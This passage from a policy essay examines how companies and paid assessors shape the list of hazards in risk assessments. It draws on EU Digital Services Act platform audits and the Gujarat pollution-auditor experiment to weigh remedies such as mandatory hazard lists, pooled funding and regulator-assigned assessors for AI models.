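Some omissions reflect a judgment about which harms matter most, rather than a mistake or an attempt to save money. Suppose one hazard might kill 60 people in a single accident, and another might deprive two million teenagers of an hour of sleep every night. A developer's engineers can estimate both figures, but they can't determine by testing which harm deserves more attention. Their expertise gives them no special authority on that question, and their answer will affect other people too.

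Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. In its assessment, X listed the policy only as a safeguard. FTI Consulting thought the policy could also create risk, because the posts stay up, and expected X to assess both effects. Treating the policy only as a safeguard let X avoid a public argument about how much harmful speech is acceptable, though such a judgement can look technical.

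A company can also change a safeguard listed in its own risk assessment without consulting the people affected. X's first assessment listed blocking as one way to protect users from gender-based violence. In 2024, X changed the feature so that blocked accounts could still read a user's public posts, and the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group reports wide criticism that this increased the danger to women.

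The public can have a say through legislation, as it did when EU legislators put mental well-being into the DSA, or by taking part in the assessment. The DSA's recitals advise platforms to test their assumptions with the groups most affected by a risk and to involve independent experts and civil society. But ECNL found it was still unclear how such consultations had influenced the platforms' assessments.

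Outsiders have interests and limits too. Auditors who gave no opinion on the platforms under investigation may have been protecting themselves. An evaluator earns more from a long list of hazards than from a short one. Campaigners will press for the inclusion of the harms they campaign against. ECNL points out that many civil society organisations lack the technical expertise to analyse platform data. A government could misuse the power to define harm, for instance by listing criticism of its policies as a danger to public order.

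Outsiders can also judge their own work generously. KPMG audits platforms itself, and its *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) describes a fall in negative opinions from 11 to 6 per cent in the second year as a steady improvement in audit outcomes. Platforms may have complied better, but some auditors may also have become less strict.

These objections are good reasons not to give any single outsider complete control of the list of hazards. They are weaker reasons for leaving that control with the developer, which has the largest financial interest.

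### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects assessors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution three times a year. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

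The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had drawn at random.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund, whatever they found.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew this could happen but not where.
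- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The last change left the average fee where it was:

0.5 × 52,500 + 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.25 × 35,000 = 45,000 rupees.

Toward the end of the experiment, the researchers also had engineers check some plants under the old system and found that 29 per cent of the audits there had falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For airborne particles, 59 per cent of plants broke the law but standard audits caught only 7 per cent, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013).

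The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants that had not chosen or paid them. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most.

The old system had formal safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Koivula and Tlaie recommend similar rotation for AI assessors, but Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation alone achieves little if the company still chooses each assessor.

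Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped. They also think the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could still bribe an auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still attract customers.

### From smoke to software

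The Gujarat finding probably applies best to AI test results. An evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to describe a worrying score gently, just as an auditor had a reason to report a reading as slightly below the limit. Some AI evaluators are non-profits that would lose their credibility if they did this, so false reporting may be much rarer among them. But they also depend on developers for access to models, and paying their fees from a central fund would not change that.

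The result is much weaker evidence about how hazards are chosen, because Gujarat's rules had already fixed the list of pollutants, as a federal register had for the American factories that Bennear studied. An honest auditor could have called a plant compliant even if it had released a poison that was not on the list.

Back-checks would also be harder to apply to AI, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney but nobody knows the true number of hazards in an AI model. A regulator could ask a second team to write its own list for a randomly chosen fifth of models and compare the two lists. It should not pay the teams according to how well their lists agree. Only 17 of the 83 failures identified by the two English hospital teams appeared on both lists, and paying for agreement would punish a team for finding something unusual.

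Random assignment also needs enough qualified assessors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in Gujarat. If only two organisations can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a random draw offers little protection against a developer that has a good relationship with both.

### What each remedy would fix

The proposals for reducing the developer's influence deal with different parts of the problem.

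| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory minimum list | Omission of known hazards, comparison between developers, public choice of values | Hazards that nobody has listed yet |
| Right for assessors to add hazards | Hazards that both the law and the developer missed | Assessors who are afraid to use the right |
| Written reasons for every exclusion | Hidden judgements about cost and values | Hazards that nobody considered |
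| Pooled funding | Assessors' financial dependence on one developer | Control over access and scope |
| Assignment by a regulator | Choice of a lenient assessor, dismissal of a critical one | Too few qualified assessors, the regulator's own interests |

A mandatory minimum list, such as the Code's four specified risks, prevents a company from saving money by ignoring a hazard that its competitors have to test. The DSA shows that the wording of each entry matters too. Every platform's assessment covered illegal content, but several discussed well-being without properly examining addictive design. An entry such as "features that encourage minors to use the product compulsively" would have been harder to satisfy with a discussion of harmful posts.

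**A right for assessors to add hazards** would help with any that were not foreseen when the list was written. The right would need a limit, which could follow the Board's rule for its annual report. A hazard would go onto the developer's list only if several independent experts supported adding it, and the developer would then have to assess it. The right would mean little if the developer could replace the assessor, as X replaced FTI Consulting.

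The remedy that takes the least work is to require written reasons for every exclusion. Testing 1,000 suggested risks would take 20,000 working days in the earlier example, but if an employee needed an hour to explain each exclusion, explaining all 1,000 would take about 125 working days. A developer that omitted mental health would have to say whether it thought the harm unlikely, too small or somebody else's responsibility, and outsiders could dispute the answer. The developer could give the same vague reason for every exclusion, so somebody would have to read the reasons and reject poor ones. Publishing the reasons would help, except where they would assist an attacker.

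Koivula and Tlaie propose **pooled funding** through an AI Assessment Fund. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For annual spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, that gives

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million and 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million.

Under one proposal, an independent non-profit would run a fund that selects and pays the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, could bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. The fund would then need rules to prevent the companies from influencing its choices. It could pay for a search for unlisted hazards only if its terms allowed one.

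If a regulator assigned the assessor, the developer would have no say in who examines it. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that the state also set their fee in advance. The fee matters because an assigned assessor who is paid too little may still skip the work. For AI, the regulator would also have to secure access to the model and decide what the assessor may examine.
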